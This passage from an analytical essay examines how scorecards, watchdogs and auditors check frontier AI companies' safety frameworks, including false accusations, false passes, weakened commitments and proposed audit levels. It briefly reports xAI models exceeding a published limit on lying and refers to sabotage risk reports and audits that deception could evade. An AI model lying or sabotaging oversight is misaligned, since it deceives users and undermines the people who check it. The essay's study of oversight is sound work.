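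The other scorecards give readers less information about how reliable their scores are. Stelling and colleagues revised their scores until disagreements were "minimal" but do not report how many there were at first. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and AI Lab Watch was largely one person's work. SaferAI's results give a rough idea of the uncertainty. It gave Anthropic 35% in July 2025 and 34% in the later study, although Anthropic does not seem to have changed its policy in between. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is therefore too small to matter.

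### How a check produces a false accusation

A checker who misreads which models a promise covers can wrongly accuse a company of breaking it. Anyone who accused OpenAI of violating its White House pledge over GPT-4.1 probably made this mistake.

A checker can also miss a document. Wang and colleagues note that companies often withdraw documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Most of the companies in their study scored zero for protecting model weights, which means only that they published too little to show that they protect them, not that the weights are unprotected. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practices.

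Other false accusations come from treating a hope as a promise. A summary of OpenAI's framework that leaves out the words "where appropriate and practicable" makes its optional risk tiers look mandatory. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google made a smaller mistake of this kind by overstating what the company had promised about outside testing.

Checkers can avoid most of these errors by quoting the whole clause, saving a dated copy of the page and asking the company for any missing document before publishing. A mistaken charge is easy for the company to rebut and can distract from stronger charges in the same complaint.

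### How a check produces a false pass

False passes probably get less attention because companies have no reason to complain about them. They often result from boilerplate, such as a model card that gives every risk a heading and a score but doesn't explain what the scores mean. In July 2025, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found that companies usually left out the reasoning "explicitly linking a given evaluation or experimental procedure to the risk".

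A card can also repeat the framework's language, as SpaceXAI's did when it placed Grok 4.6 below thresholds that the framework never quantified. A checker who only matched headings would mark such a card as complete. One way to avoid this mistake is to ignore every sentence the company could have written before testing the model and see what evidence is left.

Joining an organisation can also earn credit. All 16 companies in the White House study got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers weren't sure that companies shared information about risks there, so they required more evidence for a separate point on sharing it. But the first point still counted towards each company's total.

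Scorers also have to trust the companies to some extent. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

Finally, a company can pass a document check by promising very little. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments and have not published frameworks, so a check can't show that they breached either. Reviewers for the institute's index still count this against them, because they grade companies against absolute standards as well as the companies' own promises.

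### Whether strict checking encourages vaguer promises

If checkers look only for broken promises, a company can protect itself by making fewer of them or wording them loosely. xAI's history fits this worry. It published a numerical limit on lying, released models that exceeded it, faced criticism, and later removed the limit. Stelling and colleagues document other promises that became weaker when xAI and Google revised their frameworks in 2025:

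| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google | A threshold for speeding up AI research gave an example, double the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
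| Google | The framework named three councils involved in governance | It refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google | No provision on competitors | Google may take account of how little risk a model adds relative to competitors' models |

Each change makes a breach harder to prove. Outsiders can't tell whether fear of being checked caused the changes, because neither company published a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may instead have learned that its original promise was badly designed, or may have simplified its public text without changing what it does.

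In xAI's case, the timing suggests another explanation. Its February 2025 draft included specific capability thresholds, but the final framework in August did not. Grok 4, released between the two, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Keeping the thresholds would have meant acting on them, so xAI had a reason to drop them even if nobody outside the company was checking.

Anthropic (2026) explained why it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, citing more than two years' experience with what had worked and what had not, as well as the argument about competitors. A good explanation makes such a change easier to judge, but Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental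 design principle.

In the revision, Anthropic promised less about stopping and more about letting outsiders examine its reasoning, so counting only the weakened clauses would miss part of the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has sections on risk reports and on how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get.

Strict checking seems to treat ambitious companies unfairly in one respect. Checkers accused Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI of breaking or weakening their rules, which was possible only because those companies had published rules. SB 53 adds the threat of legal penalties to the criticism. Promises are also easier to make when few people check them. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. One explanation they offer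 is that smaller developers face less pressure to carry out what they write.

Scorecards partly correct for this. The changes in the table above lowered both companies' SaferAI scores on several criteria, and Anthropic, which has the highest score for its promises, also leads the broader rankings. The incentive to be vague is real, but there is little evidence that checkers have caused companies to weaken their frameworks. Competition and the growing abilities of the companies' own models explain at least as much of the weakening. Checkers can reduce the incentive by reporting a dropped promise as prominently as a broken one, and by recording when a company never made a promise.

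### The checkers' own interests

A checker's aims affect which company it targets more than they affect the dates it reports for a document. PauseAI UK chose Google partly because DeepMind is in London. The Midas Project made both of its SB 53 complaints against OpenAI. The number of accusations against a company therefore partly reflects how much attention it gets, and a company with none may not have been checked.

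Scorers have interests too. SaferAI's criteria come from a risk management proposal that its founder helped write, so it grades companies on how closely they follow its own advice. The Future of Life Institute says it chose its panelists partly because they had no conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. This doesn't seem to have distorted the overall ranking, since the panel put OpenAI second and Musk's xAI seventh.

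Evaluators who work with developers depend on them for access and sometimes for money, so they have a reason to be lenient.

The companies can also put pressure on their critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its plans to restructure, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for the opposition and whether the groups were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

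OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding, since Musk owns a competitor and a hidden link between a litigant and a supposedly independent critic would matter to readers and a court. But asking for messages with legislators about AI policy goes well beyond funding. Small nonprofits have to spend time and money answering such demands, and their sources may become less willing to talk. Neither side's motives change what a system card contains, so a checker can best protect itself by publishing both its funding and the documents behind each charge.

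### Compliance review with access to internal records

Document checkers reach many of their "cannot be determined" verdicts because they lack internal evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines the main alternative, in which an independent reviewer goes into a company and checks whether it follows its own framework. By then, Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews. But the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its procedure without asking whether the procedure reduced the risk.

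Homewood and colleagues list four kinds of evidence a reviewer could use: how the company says it governs itself, the internal reports and system documentation that put those rules into practice, what staff say happens, and the models and monitoring systems. In the least ambitious of the three reviews they describe, an accounting firm reads mainly published documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. Such a review would add little to what outside checkers can already see, and the announcement could easily become a false pass.

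In the most comprehensive version, an accounting firm and technical experts would conduct a review every 12 months using all four kinds of evidence. The company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. Such reviewers could have found out when Google ran its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or how many OpenAI staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally, because an audit can be right about one product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

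| Level | Duration | What auditors would see | What could still escape them | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Internal safety arguments, decision records, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
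| 3: High | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing use, and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level one for frontier AI generally and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's early review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at level one. They stress that the costs are very uncertain. Even several million dollars a year would be a minor expense for OpenAI or Google, but it could be prohibitive for a small developer.

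Security is a more serious objection, because reviewers would see information that could help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that companies vet reviewers, record which files they open and keep the most sensitive material in controlled rooms. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. Employees may also hide problems from a reviewer because they fear retaliation or would profit from a launch.

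An auditor that wants to keep a large client also has a reason to find it compliant. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings from financial auditing. They propose a body to oversee the auditors and, at the third level, payment from a source other than the company under audit. Some contributors to the proposal have a stake in it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from more auditing, and of a company that insures AI risks.

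Some of these disputes would have remained even if reviewers had had internal access. A reviewer who had seen OpenAI's test results for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, would still have had to interpret the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards. Homewood and colleagues accept that vague commitments can turn a review into a box-ticking exercise. They suggest that companies replace optional clauses with conditions that trigger a specific action, and that reviewers identify any wording too vague to assess.

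A review that tests only compliance also leaves companies with an incentive to promise less. It might even strengthen that incentive, since a reviewer with internal access would catch more breaches of precise promises. Brundage and colleagues avoid this by having auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies, so a company whose framework promises little could still fail. But the industry has few established practices on questions such as how much risk is acceptable, so someone would have to write a standard first.
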